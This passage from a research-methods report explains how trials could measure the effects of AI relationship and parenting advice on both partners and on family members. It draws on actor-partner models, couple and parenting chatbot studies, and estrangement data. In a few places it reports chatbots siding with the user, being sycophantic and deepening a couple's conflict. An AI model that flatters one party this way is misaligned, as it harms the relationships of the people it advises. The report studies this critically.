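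Y₁ = c₁ + aT + e₁

Y₂ = c₂ + pT + e₂

T is 1 if the advice seeker is in the AI group and 0 if they are in the comparison group. The constants c₁ and c₂ are now the average scores of advice seekers and partners in the comparison group. The actor effect, a, is the difference in average satisfaction between advice seekers in the two groups, and the partner effect, p, is the same difference between their partners. Because the groups are assigned at random, both differences estimate the effect of the advice.

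The partner effect covers every way the advice can affect Tom, including through Nadia's silence, any apology she makes, the plans she stops discussing with him and his reaction if he finds the conversation on her phone. The trial can't show what would happen if Tom also consulted a chatbot. For that, researchers would need four groups of couples, in which only one partner, only the other, both or neither received AI advice.

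Researchers also have to decide who the advice seeker is in every couple before they randomise, including couples in the comparison arm, so that they can compare the scores of people in the same role. These roles also distinguish the partners in same-sex couples, whom Gonzalez and Griffin class as exchangeable because no theoretically meaningful characteristic, such as gender, tells them apart.

Suppose such a trial has 200 couples in each group, and everyone answers the 16-item Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI-16) four months later. Scores have a standard deviation of 17 and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. These are the invented results:

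| | AI advice | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice seekers | 63 | 59 | 4 | 0.7 to 7.3 |
| Partners | 56 | 61 | −5 | −8.3 to −1.7 |
| Average of the two | 59.5 | 60 | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.4 |
| Advice seeker's score minus partner's | 7 | −2 | 9 | 5.7 to 12.3 |

Only the analysis with separate actor and partner effects shows that the advice made advice seekers happier and their partners unhappier, perhaps because the chatbot encouraged the seekers to insist on what they wanted and their partners gave in. Researchers who had surveyed only the advice seekers would have found a statistically significant gain, with an effect size d of 0.24 (4 ÷ 17), and would probably have concluded that AI advice improves relationships. If they had instead averaged each couple's scores, they would have found almost no change and concluded that the advice makes little difference.

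The correlation between partners' scores also affects how many couples a trial needs. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 on advice seekers alone takes about 400 couples per group. If the advice helped both partners equally and the correlation were 0.5, averaging their scores would cut the variance by a quarter, and about 300 couples per group would be enough. Averaging doesn't help to detect the effect on the partner separately, because that estimate depends mainly on the partners' own scores. A trial just large enough to detect an effect on Nadia could therefore miss a smaller one on Tom.

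Missing answers can also distort the results. The statistical methods that Gonzalez and Griffin describe can include couples in which only one partner replied, so researchers need not discard that partner's answers. But if the unhappiest partners are the ones who stop replying, researchers will still underestimate the harm from AI advice.

Medical trials have produced results similar to the invented one. *New Challenges in Psycho‐Oncology Research III* reviewed trials of psychological support for men with prostate cancer and their partners. In three trials of programmes for couples, every reported effect on patients was an improvement, but some outcomes for partners were worse than with usual care. In one, partners became more distressed about sexual function. In another, satisfaction and intimacy fell among partners who had started with high levels of both.

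Another 29 trials in the review found benefits, mostly for patients, so harm to partners was not the usual result. Trials that measure many outcomes will also find a few apparent harms by chance. But helping one member of a couple doesn't necessarily help the other or the relationship. None of the trials significantly improved partners' quality of life, and none of those aimed at one person significantly affected relationship outcomes.

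*Comparing the effects of a mindfulness versus relaxation intervention* is closer in design to a trial of private advice, because it also surveyed the partners of people who did the exercises. In both groups, the partners became more satisfied and less distressed about the relationship, and these changes lasted until the follow-up. The partners' results mostly did not differ between the groups, except that excitement about the relationship fell in the mindfulness group and later rose in the relaxation group. The two treatments may therefore have affected partners' excitement differently, but as with the chatbot Amanda and its writing exercise, similar gains in two treated groups don't show that either treatment worked. The study does show that researchers can get answers from partners at every stage.

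### When the outcome belongs to the couple

Some outcomes belong to the couple as a whole. Nadia and Tom can differ in how satisfied they are, but they had the same number of quarrels last week, even if they remember different numbers. For such outcomes, researchers can use the common fate model. *Application of the dyadic data analysis in behavioral medicine research* explains that this model assumes that partners' scores are alike because something affects both people, and not because the partners affect each other. For a trial of advice, it could look like this:

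Y₁ = m₁ + F + e₁

Y₂ = m₂ + F + e₂

F = kT + u

F is the state of the couple, such as how much they actually quarrel compared with the average couple in the comparison arm. Researchers can't observe F directly, so they use the model to estimate it from what the two reports have in common. The constants m₁ and m₂ are the average answers of advice seekers and partners in the comparison arm, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors in each person's report. T is again the treatment, k is its effect on the couple, and u is everything else that makes some couples quarrel more than others.

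This model suits reports of the same events, such as quarrels or evenings spent together, because it treats disagreement between the partners as error. It also suits things that partners can only do jointly. *Delineating the dyadic coping process in HIV serodiscordant male couples* used it to analyse daily diaries from couples in which one man had HIV and the other did not. The topics included whether the men saw the illness as a shared problem and how they coped with it together, which are both features of the couple.

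The common fate model is a poor choice for satisfaction when advice might help one partner and hurt the other, because it allows only one effect, k. In the invented trial, it would estimate k at about −0.5 and fit the partners' opposite changes poorly. Researchers could use the common fate model for quarrels and the actor-partner model for satisfaction in the same trial, if they decide this before seeing the results.

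### AI tools that couples use together

A few studies of AI have collected data from both partners, though none tested private advice. In *ASIDE*, ten couples each brought a text-message argument that was more than a week old. The software replayed the argument as a cartoon scene, with thought bubbles showing an AI's guesses about what each person had been feeling. Working separately, both partners corrected the guesses about themselves and then the guesses about each other. They then watched the scene together and compared what each had felt with what the other had assumed.

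One participant discovered that she had misread her partner's suggestion that they cool down for a bit. She thought he was starting a long silence, but he wanted only a short pause before carrying on. A chatbot given only her account could not have corrected this, because she would have presented her misreading as fact.

The participants answered questions about themselves on seven-point scales before and after the session. The researchers tested the changes twice, first treating the 20 people as separate data points and then averaging the changes within each couple, which gave ten data points.

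| Self-rated outcome | Median before | Median after | p, counting people | p, counting couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the partner's perspective | 5.00 | 5.75 | 0.056 | 0.101 |
| Confidence in understanding that perspective | 4.17 | 5.33 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Engaging with the conflict | 5.00 | 6.12 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| Empathic concern | 5.83 | 6.33 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The two results for confidence and empathy stayed significant in the stricter test. The published effect sizes also make it possible to estimate how similar the changes were within couples, by rearranging the formula for the variance of a couple's average:

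ρ = 2 × (effect size counting people ÷ effect size counting couples)² − 1

For perspective-taking, this gives a correlation of 2 × (0.45 ÷ 0.58)² − 1, or about 0.2. For confidence, it gives 2 × (0.88 ÷ 1.28)² − 1, or about −0.05. Partners' changes can apparently be much less alike than their satisfaction scores might be. But estimates from ten couples are very rough, and the true correlations could be far from these.

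The session increased people's confidence more clearly than their perspective-taking. This may not be a good sign, because *ASIDE* cites research in which trying to imagine another person's view made people more confident without making them more accurate. The software recorded what each person had felt and what the other had assumed, so a larger study could test whether couples become more accurate too. The study had no comparison group, so the couples might have gained as much from talking about the argument for an hour.

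Jiang and colleagues compared three chatbots, with 12 couples using each. Most participants were dating, and their average age was 25. Partners joined a group chat from separate places, and the chatbot asked both of them about a nearly perfect day, a dream they hadn't pursued and something people often miss about them. The most elaborate chatbot then asked them to respond to each other, for instance by saying how they could support the other's dream. The researchers measured closeness with a single question, in which people choose one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles.

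Closeness rose only with that version, but couples using it typically talked for 80 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the version that only offered encouragement and 13 for the version that only asked the questions. The extra time together may explain part of the difference. The analysis also seems to have counted people instead of couples. The main statistical models had a term for each participant but none for each couple, and the researchers describe no correction for couples in the test of closeness.

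Allowing for similarity between partners could make the closeness result statistically non-significant. The published test statistic, F, was 4.13 when counting 72 people, and the adjustment would reduce it to roughly 4.13 ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between partners' changes in closeness. With 36 couples, F has to exceed about 3.3 to be significant, so the finding holds only if ρ was below about 0.25. That is possible, given the low estimates from the ten couples who replayed their arguments, but far from certain. The researchers also advise some caution, because the effect was slightly smaller than the study could reliably detect.

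Chan and colleagues, who tested software that suggests gentler wording during arguments by text, also analysed individuals. Eighteen couples took part in staged arguments. The researchers excluded five people whose screens were too small, which left 31 people, made up of 15 couples and one person whose partner had been excluded. After each argument, participants rated how the conversation had changed the quality of their relationship. The median rating was 5.67 out of 7 with each of the two versions that suggested new wording, and 5.00 with no help.

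The difference was clearly significant for the friendlier version (p = 0.004) but only just for the neutral one (p = 0.047). Both partners rated the same conversation, so even a slight positive correlation between their answers would push the neutral version's p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. People also knew which version they had used. A rating given minutes after a staged argument is also weak evidence of how the relationship will be a month later.

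With such data, the actor-partner model could separate the effect of softening a message from the effect of receiving a softened one. X would be the number of messages each person softened after a prompt, and Y would be that person's rating of the argument. The actor effect would show whether people feel better about an argument after softening their own messages, and the partner effect would show whether they feel better when their partner does so. Chan and colleagues compared the versions of the software but did not separate these effects. Both partners used the software, so a good rating could reflect either effect.

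In all three studies, both partners agreed to use an AI tool and knew the other was using it. One participant in *ASIDE* thought this willingness alone solved half the problem. Couples who volunteer together may therefore do better than couples in which one person asks for advice in secret, even if the AI's replies are equally good. The software for arguments came closest to private advice, because each person saw only their own prompts and could not tell whether a gentle message was in their partner's own words.

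Partners may also each consult a chatbot privately. If Tom had described the dinner to one too, it might have told him that Nadia owed him an apology. In an earlier interview for *ASIDE*, a woman said that her partner's AI had been given only his account and "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She warned that when partners consult AI separately, the AIs analyse the conflict but the partners don't come to understand each other.

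### When the partner doesn't know about the AI

Nadia's conversation with the chatbot affects Tom for months, though he doesn't know it took place. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, call this a covert triad, meaning a relationship that seems to involve two people but also includes an AI whose involvement only one of them knows about. They define an AI as a third party, rather than a tool, when it goes beyond correcting spelling and interprets the partner or suggests what to say and why. Nadia's chatbot would therefore count even though she never sent Tom anything it wrote.

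The study draws on 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 62 are accounts by people who had used AI in their relationships, and 26 are by people whose partners had used it. The rest are commentary, journalism, advice, satire and advertising. Users often said that the feelings were their own and that they had needed help only with the words.

Many partners saw the use of AI differently from the person using it. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. Such discoveries changed how people saw messages they had already received and believed. Partners also objected to AI advice they knew about. A man whose girlfriend regularly consulted ChatGPT told *Vice* he felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during their arguments.

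Some reactions were positive. One wife was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided it showed he cared and said it had made it easier to start some difficult conversations. Another couple, who kept arguing about chores, openly used ChatGPT's voice mode together and asked it to explain each side to the other, so the AI acted more like a mediator. But Wang and Luppi found far more negative than positive responses when people disclosed their use of AI.

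That imbalance doesn't show how most partners would react. The researchers searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which they acknowledge probably turned up too many cases of secret and disputed use. People are also more likely to post about a betrayal than about a helpful message. The 26 accounts come only from partners who found out, so the study has no evidence from people in Tom's position, who may notice only that their partner has become colder or kinder.

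Experiments can show how people judge a message when they know that AI helped write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat messages with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In one experiment, the researchers added a note to some messages saying that AI had helped write parts of them. They predicted that the note would make a sender seem less warm when thanking someone or apologising, but not when bragging or blaming. If they are right, AI help would do senders the most harm in messages that help repair a relationship. However, the participants were judging a stranger, and a partner who has lived with the sender for years knows much more about the sender's character.

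Telling the partner about the AI use may not fully solve the problem. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan, Liu and Pan on intimate messages, in which greater use of AI made the messages seem less authentic and less effortful. A brief disclosure by the sender made up for only part of the loss.

The partner effect in a trial therefore combines the results of what the advice seeker does with the results of being found out:

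partner effect = effect of the advice seeker's behaviour + share of partners who find out × effect of finding out

Suppose AI advice makes people kinder, which raises their partners' satisfaction by two points, but partners who discover the conversations with the AI become ten points less satisfied. The average effect is a gain of one point if one partner in ten finds out (2 − 0.1 × 10) and a loss of one point if three in ten do (2 − 0.3 × 10). The same advice could therefore look helpful after a month and harmful after a year, because more partners would have found out by then.

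Researchers who ask partners for consent have to tell them that AI may be involved, so a trial can't fully reproduce secret use. Partners who know from the start may never feel deceived, which would make the advice look better than it is in ordinary life. Or they may suspect that AI was behind every carefully worded sentence, which would make the advice look worse.

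## Measuring effects on parents, children and other relatives

Suppose Leila asks a chatbot what to do about her 14-year-old daughter, Maya, who keeps coming home late, and takes Maya's phone away for a month on its advice. Her husband, Sam, thinks this is too harsh and tells her so in front of Maya. Leila asked about one relationship, but the advice has affected all three relationships in the household. A family of n people contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so a family of four has six and a family of five has ten.

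Power is also less equal between a parent and child than in most couples. Leila can confiscate Maya's phone, but Maya can't take her mother's phone or move out. If they argue less a month later, they may be getting on better, or Maya may have learned that arguing doesn't help. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of language models in family learning and found limited evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules.

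Maya is too young to give legal consent to take part in research, so a parent normally has to give permission, and researchers also ask Maya whether she agrees. This means a parent decides whether she may answer questions about that parent's own behaviour, including harsh parenting. If she answers at home, she may write what she thinks a parent would like to read. In a trial in rural China, children filled in their questionnaires at school and parents returned theirs the next day, according to a plan that Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote before they analysed the results.

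### Family questionnaires

Researchers have separate tools for the whole family, for one parent and one child, and for two parents raising a child together.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| McMaster Family Assessment Device (FAD), 60 items | Problem solving, communication, roles, emotional response and involvement, rules for behaviour, general functioning | Each family member aged about 12 or over |
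| FACES IV, 62 items | Closeness and flexibility, each in healthy and extreme forms, plus communication and satisfaction | Each family member aged about 12 or over |
| Child-Parent Relationship Scale, 15 items in the short form | Closeness and conflict with one child | The parent |
| Coparenting Relationship Scale, 35 items | Agreement, support, undermining, arguing in front of the child | Each parent |

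People answer the FAD on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores mean worse functioning. Researchers often treat an average above 2 on its 12 general questions as unhealthy. All the questions are about "the family", which is a weakness in a trial of advice because Maya could be thinking of her mother when she answers, while Sam thinks of the household's evenings in general.

FACES IV, by the family psychologist David Olson, rests on the idea that a family can be too close as well as too distant. It has one score for balanced closeness, one for disengagement and one for enmeshment, which means that relatives are so involved with each other that they have little independence. A summary ratio combines them:

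cohesion ratio = balanced closeness ÷ ((disengagement + enmeshment) ÷ 2)

A ratio above 1 suggests more healthy closeness than unhealthy extremes. Suppose a family scores 50 for balanced closeness, 20 for disengagement and 60 for enmeshment, which gives a ratio of 1.25. A chatbot then urges the daughter to set firm boundaries, and a few months later disengagement is 60 and enmeshment is 20. The ratio is still 1.25, although the family has gone from too close to too distant. Researchers who study advice about boundaries should therefore report each score separately.

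The Child-Parent Relationship Scale would show whether Leila feels close to Maya, but it was written for parents of younger children and has no version for Maya to answer. The coparenting scale would pick up Sam's objection in front of Maya. It is also useful after a divorce, when parents' cooperation still matters even though their satisfaction as a couple no longer does.

### How far parents and adolescents agree

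Parents and teenagers in the same home can rate their family life quite differently. *Family-to-work conflict linked to psychological distress and family life satisfaction* measured satisfaction with family life in mothers, fathers and adolescents. After adjusting for the parents' work pressures and other factors, the correlation was 0.52 between mothers and fathers, 0.49 between fathers and adolescents, and 0.34 between mothers and adolescents. Squaring the last figure, a mother's satisfaction accounts for only about 12% of the variation in her child's. By the method used for couples, three relatives with these correlations provide about as much information on the family's average as 1.6 unrelated people.

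Low correlations of this kind don't mean that anyone is wrong, since Leila can be content with family life while Maya is miserable. But agreement is also modest when people describe the same child. In 1987 the psychologist Thomas Achenbach and two colleagues pooled 119 studies of children's emotional and behavioural problems. The average correlation was 0.60 between reports from similar informants, such as two parents, and 0.22 between children's reports on themselves and other people's reports on them.

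Researchers would learn little about how adolescents experienced the advice from a trial in which only parents answer. As with couples, averaging everyone's answers is a problem because a gain for two parents could hide a loss for their child.

### Splitting one relative's view of another

Suppose Maya says she gets almost no support from her mother. *A Practical Tool for Family Assessment Based on the Social Relations Model* discusses a similar puzzle, in which a family therapist wants to know why a child feels anxious about his or her father. The child may be anxious about everyone, the father may make everyone anxious, the trouble may lie between these two, or the whole family may be like that. The social relations model separates these explanations. To use it, researchers ask every member of the family to rate every other member. *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*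 gives the formula for person i's rating of person j:

Xᵢⱼ = Fam + Actᵢ + Parⱼ + Relᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fam | The general level of ratings in this family |
| Actᵢ (actor) | How much higher or lower person i rates relatives in general |
| Parⱼ (partner) | How much higher or lower relatives in general rate person j |
| Relᵢⱼ (relationship) | What is particular to i's view of j |
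| eᵢⱼ | Measurement error |

In this model, "actor" describes how a person tends to rate others, and "partner" describes how others tend to rate that person. In the actor-partner model, the same terms refer to the effects of something like AI advice.

Suppose Leila, Sam and Maya rate how much support they get from each other, from 0 to 10:

| Person giving the rating | Leila | Sam | Maya | Average given |
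|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | – | 7 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Sam | 6 | – | 7 | 6.5 |
| Maya | 1 | 6 | – | 3.5 |
| Average received | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The family component is the overall average, 6. The averages in the last column can't serve as actor effects, because each person rates different people. Sam and Leila both rate Maya, but Sam's average is lower partly because he also has to rate Leila, who gets low marks, while Leila rates Sam, who gets higher ones. For three people, the correction is:

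actor effect = (4 × average given + 2 × average received − 6 × family average) ÷ 3

partner effect = (4 × average received + 2 × average given − 6 × family average) ÷ 3

Maya's actor effect is (14 + 16 − 36) ÷ 3, or −2. Leila and Sam both have an actor effect of 1, despite their different averages. Leila's partner effect is −2, and the other two have partner effects of 1. Maya's rating of her mother then breaks down as follows, if we ignore measurement error:

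1 = 6 (family) − 2 (Maya as a rater) − 2 (Leila as the person rated) − 1 (Maya's view of Leila in particular)

Only one of the five points separating this rating from the family average is specific to Maya's view of Leila. Changes in the components could show how advice had affected the family. If a chatbot got Leila to listen better to everyone, both Sam and Maya would rate her higher and her partner effect would rise. If it persuaded her that her family took her for granted, she would rate both of them lower and her actor effect would fall.

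The example also shows why three people are too few. After the other components are calculated, all six relationship effects must be the same size, in this case one point up or down. Researchers could therefore never use the model to show that Maya and Leila have an unusual relationship while the other pairs are ordinary. *ARRMA*, which describes a related model, gives four people as the minimum for a design in which everyone rates everyone else, and a family of four supplies 12 ratings instead of six. Researchers can analyse families of three only by making extra assumptions.

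Even with four people, researchers can't separate the relationship component from error using a single rating of each relationship. Maya's last missing point might reflect something lasting between her and her mother, or an argument that morning. Researchers need at least two questions about each relationship to tell these apart. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* extends the model to follow the components over time, as a trial would need to.

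### Estrangement and reconciliation

Estrangement, unlike divorce, has no clear date and may not last. A daughter who stops answering her mother's calls, for example, may ring again at Christmas. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of estrangement, and their figures depend heavily on it.

The sociologist Rin Reczek and colleagues used American survey data on 8,495 relationships with mothers and 8,119 with fathers. According to ScienceBlog, they counted adult children as estranged if they had no contact with the parent, or had very little contact and said the relationship was not close. Between 1994 and 2018, 6% reported a period of estrangement from their mother and 26% from their father. The estrangement ended in 81% of cases involving mothers and 69% of those involving fathers.

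Karl Pillemer, a sociologist at Cornell University, ran a national survey for his book *Fault Lines* (2020), in which 27% of American adults said they were estranged from a relative and about 10% from a parent or child. Both figures are for estrangements at the time of the survey, and the 27% includes siblings and more distant relatives, so they can't be compared directly with Reczek's. There are no data on whether estrangement is becoming more common, according to The Economist's *How many American children have cut contact with their parents?*, so nobody can check whether rates have risen since people began asking chatbots about their families.

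Reczek's figures for reconciliation are surprisingly high, but they include every case in which the answers no longer meet the definition of estrangement. A son who goes from no calls to one a month may be counted as reconciled without having forgiven anyone. When Pillemer and two colleagues studied older mothers over seven years, none of those with an estranged child described a true reconciliation. Many had contact with the child, but it was often irregular, tense or unwanted, and sometimes was only a greeting card.

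The two studies also asked different people. Reczek told PsyPost that her team had only the adult children's reports and that data from parents would be very useful. *From family estrangement to empowered exits* reviews earlier research in which parents more often attributed the estrangement to events such as a divorce, while children attributed it to the parent's behaviour, such as disrespect for their values or boundaries. An estranged daughter who asks a chatbot for advice would therefore probably give it a different explanation than her mother would.

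Contact can also stop and start repeatedly. Scientific American's *Family Estrangement* describes research in which only 29% of people who had cut off contact with their mothers had stayed out of contact without a break. *Communication Surrounding Estrangement* describes a "cycle of reunification", in which an adult child gets back in touch, finds that nothing has changed and leaves again. If a trial has only one follow-up, it could fall during a temporary return to contact, and the relationship could be recorded as repaired. Researchers would do better to ask both sides several times, with separate questions about contact and closeness.

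If a company followed AI users who were estranged from their mothers and found that four in five had resumed contact after some years, that would be no better than the rate in Reczek's data. New estrangements are hard to study because they are rare. If the 6% for mothers were spread evenly over ten years, about 0.6% of people would become estranged each year. A one-year trial would need about 3,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting advice that doubled this rate.

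A new estrangement isn't always harmful. Abuse is among the reasons people give for cutting off contact, and some report more independence afterwards. As with separation in couples, a trial should record how both people are doing and whether they are safe.

### Trials of parenting chatbots

Researchers have tested parenting chatbots in larger and longer trials than AI advice for couples. Most teach a fixed set of skills. ParentText, for example, sends parents short prewritten lessons through messaging apps and uses set rules to decide what to send next. The charity Parenting for Lifelong Health developed it with UNICEF, the University of Oxford and others.

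In *Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a Chinese version with 541 caregivers of children aged three to six. They randomly assigned 21 preschool classes to either the programme or a waiting list. The programme lasted two and a half months and included online group discussions led by headteachers and social workers.

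| Caregivers' reports at the end of the programme | Programme compared with waiting list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All violence towards the child | 13% lower | 4% to 20% lower |
| Physical violence | 29% lower | 16% to 39% lower |
| Emotional violence | 4% lower | 14% lower to 8% higher |
| Family functioning | 0.64 points higher | 0.18 to 1.09 higher |
| Child's behaviour problems | 0.62 points lower | 1.27 lower to 0.03 higher |

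The fall in physical violence is the most encouraging result for families in any of these trials, but one caregiver per family supplied all the data. After ten weeks of learning not to hit children, a parent may be less willing to admit hitting them, and reported violence could then fall even if nothing had changed at home. The same caregiver rated family functioning on the Family APGAR, a five-item questionnaire, so that result also reflects one person's opinion of the household.

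A year after the programme ended, caregivers reported about a third as much violence as before it began. By then the waiting-list group had also received the programme, so there was nobody to compare them with, and 42% of the original group did not answer. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since emotional violence had dropped substantially in both groups by the end of the programme.

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,461 mothers and babies in rural communities. The researchers randomly assigned the communities to a chatbot, home visits every two weeks or no extra help. The chatbot used AI to choose which expert-written activities to suggest. When the children were about two and a half, assessors tested their development directly and observed mothers and children together, so the study did not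 rely on parents' reports alone.

| Compared with no extra help | Chatbot | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Child's development, in standard deviations | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| Mother's observed emotional support | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.11) | 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Cost per child | $41 | $654 |

The chatbot helped the children a little at about a fifteenth of the cost of home visits. Neither programme produced a significant change in the mothers' observed emotional support. A child can learn more words because a parent reads more picture books, without the two becoming closer. A trial that measures only the child's progress therefore doesn't measure the relationship.

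Smaller studies have been less conclusive. *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Using a Digital Conversational Agent (Chatbot)*, a systematic review, found only three studies that reported effectiveness. In one, 91% of participants said they had used skills from the chatbot within three months, but the effect on their parenting practices was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Again, people's reports that they followed advice were poor evidence of its effect.

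It is also hard to keep parents using the programme. Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, followed 1,293 caregivers who enrolled in ParentText in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines. Half of them stopped within two days, and 94% completed less than a quarter of the lessons. In the Chinese trial, 60% completed every lesson, probably because headteachers sent reminders and children received small rewards when their parents took part. The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the people who supported its use. Human support doesn't guarantee success, though. *Effectiveness of a blended in-person and online parenting programme in reducing violence* tested meetings and group chats, without a chatbot, among 240 caregivers in Thailand and found no significant effect on child maltreatment.

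A much larger trial may give a clearer answer about ParentText alone. The University of Oxford's *5-day ParentText user experience evaluation study in South Africa* describes a trial comparing a five-lesson version of ParentText with a chatbot about hygiene, with surveys after one and three months. The university has since recruited more than 20,000 caregivers, according to its project page, but has not yet posted results there.

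### Structured lessons and open-ended advice

These trials are little help in understanding what happened to Leila. Experts had written the lessons in advance, and every parent was encouraged to praise and play with their children more and hit them less. The chatbot wrote its reply to fit Leila's own question and her account of Maya, and it could have told her to talk to Maya, punish her or overrule Sam.

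The rule-based chatbot's limits also protect its users from sycophancy. A participant in the Philippines complained about having to copy the program's exact words. A chatbot that can't interpret a parent's complaint about a teenager can't take the parent's side. But it also can't help with problems its designers didn't foresee, and Anthropic found that people ask Claude many high-stakes parenting questions, including how to care for an infant.

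Researchers have begun to study more flexible systems, mostly at the early stages of the chain. *Investigating the Quality of Chat Generative Pretrained Transformer's (ChatGPT) Parenting Advice* (2026) measured the quality of the replies by grading ChatGPT's answers to 100 questions. In *Feasibility and acceptability of the MentiParent AI chatbot*, Yirmiya, Refoua and colleagues (2026) studied whether a generative chatbot could feasibly train parents to think about what is going on in their child's mind.

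No trial has yet reported how open-ended advice from a general chatbot affects family relationships, but two trials under way come close. In one, in Hunan province, Chu and colleagues randomly assigned 78 primary-school classes, with about 2,500 children who had a parent at home, to one of three arms: an AI chatbot that answers parents' own questions, a printed guidebook, or no guidance. The chatbot runs on a DeepSeek model trained on the same material as the guidebook, so comparing those two arms should show whether personal answers add anything to general principles. Parents report how often they and their children clash, and children report scolding and physical punishment. The researchers expect to finish their report in January 2027. Their chatbot draws on UNICEF's guidelines, which an ordinary chatbot may not follow.

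The other trial will use ordinary chatbots. UC Irvine plans to recruit parents together with their children aged 12 to 17. For four weeks, one group will turn to a chatbot such as ChatGPT during arguments or serious discussions, and the other will try to take a break first. The main outcome is a scale of parent-child communication, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations. Because both groups will try something new, the trial can't show whether either approach is better than carrying on as before. It is also small. If the planned 120 participants make up 60 pairs, with 30 in each group, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.7 or more. That is several times the size of most effects in the trials of repeated chatbot use.

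## Designing a trial that could detect rupture or repair

Researchers have to settle a trial's size and comparison group, the two weak points of the UC Irvine plan, before anyone enrolls. Suppose a team wants to know whether AI advice makes couples like Nadia and Tom more likely to drift apart or to recover after a quarrel. The team recruits people who live with a partner and might ask a chatbot about the relationship, and both partners answer questionnaires.

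### What the comparison group gets

The team's first decision is what the people without the AI advice will do instead, because each choice answers a different question.

| Comparison arm | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Are couples better or worse off with AI advice than without it? | People with a chatbot on their phone may use it anyway |
| Neutral AI | Does taking the user's side change the outcome? | Readers may take neutrality as quiet approval |
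| Writing task | Does a chatbot do more than half an hour of structured thought? | If the task helps, a harmless chatbot will look bad beside it |
| A friend | Is AI better or worse than the person the seeker would have asked? | Friends differ, and some know the partner |
| Usual model | Is a new version better than the one people use now? | Both versions could be worse than nothing |

Suppose that four months later, couples' satisfaction averages 60 without AI, 57 with the usual model and 59 with a neutral one. A company that compared only the two models would report a two-point gain from the neutral model, although couples were most satisfied without AI.

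Researchers also need evidence that a neutral arm is neutral. To check theirs, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models before the study, had a language model grade a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how far the AI had validated or challenged them. A trial with couples could add another check by showing some of the replies to people in the partner's position.

For the friend arm, the team could ask every advice seeker at the start whom they would normally turn to, such as a sister, and then ask a randomly chosen group to call that person before doing anything else. The team would not control this advice, and it might be poor, but it is the advice a chatbot would replace.

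The arms should also require similar effort from participants. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not complete all 12 conversations, while 10% of the group without AI missed one of its two surveys. When one group has more to do, different kinds of people may drop out of it, so that the groups are no longer alike.

### Assigning a version or encouraging use

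The simplest trial for people who already use a chatbot is to randomly assign them to either the usual model or a changed one. Nadia would go on asking whatever she liked, and the software would send her questions to her assigned version. The team should randomize by person, not by conversation, so that she gets the same version for months. If her partner, Tom, uses the same service, both should get the same version, or each partner's outcome will reflect both versions.

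The team also has to decide who counts as a participant before the assigned version sends its first reply. If the trial included only people who came back for a second conversation, a flattering version might keep more of the angriest users, and the two groups would differ from the start.

To compare AI with no AI, researchers can randomise encouragement instead of assigning versions, because nobody can make people confide in a chatbot or reliably stop them for a year. They might send one group a free subscription and a monthly suggestion to try the chatbot when something at home is bothering them, and send the other group messages on the same dates about something else. Some people will ignore the suggestion, and some in the other group will use a chatbot anyway, but use will be higher in the first group. Researchers can then divide the difference in average outcome by the difference in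 the share who use AI to estimate the effect of use, as Levitt did with his coin tosses. If encouragement raises use from 20% to 60% and lowers average satisfaction by 0.8 points, the estimated effect on those it persuaded is −0.8 ÷ 0.4, or −2 points.

The calculation is valid only if the encouragement affects couples solely through their use of AI. A monthly message about trouble at home could break that condition by prompting people to brood over a quarrel they had forgotten. As with the coin tosses, the estimate applies only to people whose choice the encouragement changed.

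Whichever method the team chooses, its main analysis should be by intention to treat, which the Amanda trial's was not. Suppose Tom finds the conversations on Nadia's phone, they have a terrible row, and she deletes the app. An analysis of only the people who kept using the chatbot would leave out Nadia and others whom the chatbot had harmed most.

### A couple trial that lasted two years

The writing exercise in the Amanda trial came from a study that is still a good model for trials of advice. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel et al., 2013) followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area. On average, the spouses were 40 years old and had been married for 11 years. Every four months for two years, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second round on, they also described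 their most significant recent disagreement and said how distressed they were about it.

All the couples followed the same procedure in the first year. The researchers then randomly chose half of them for an additional seven-minute task at months 12, 16 and 20, for a total of 21 minutes. They asked these spouses to look at a disagreement between them from an outsider's point of view. Between rounds, they emailed these couples reminders and sent the others a friendly message on the same dates.

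The researchers put the six ratings on a common scale, with a standard deviation of roughly one, and averaged them. Marital quality fell by 0.06 points per round in the first year. In the second year it kept falling in the comparison group but levelled off among the couples who did the task. The slopes differed by 0.05 points per round, so by month 24 the task had made a difference of about 0.15 points. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.24. When the researchers tested the six ratings separately, all except commitment showed the same benefit.

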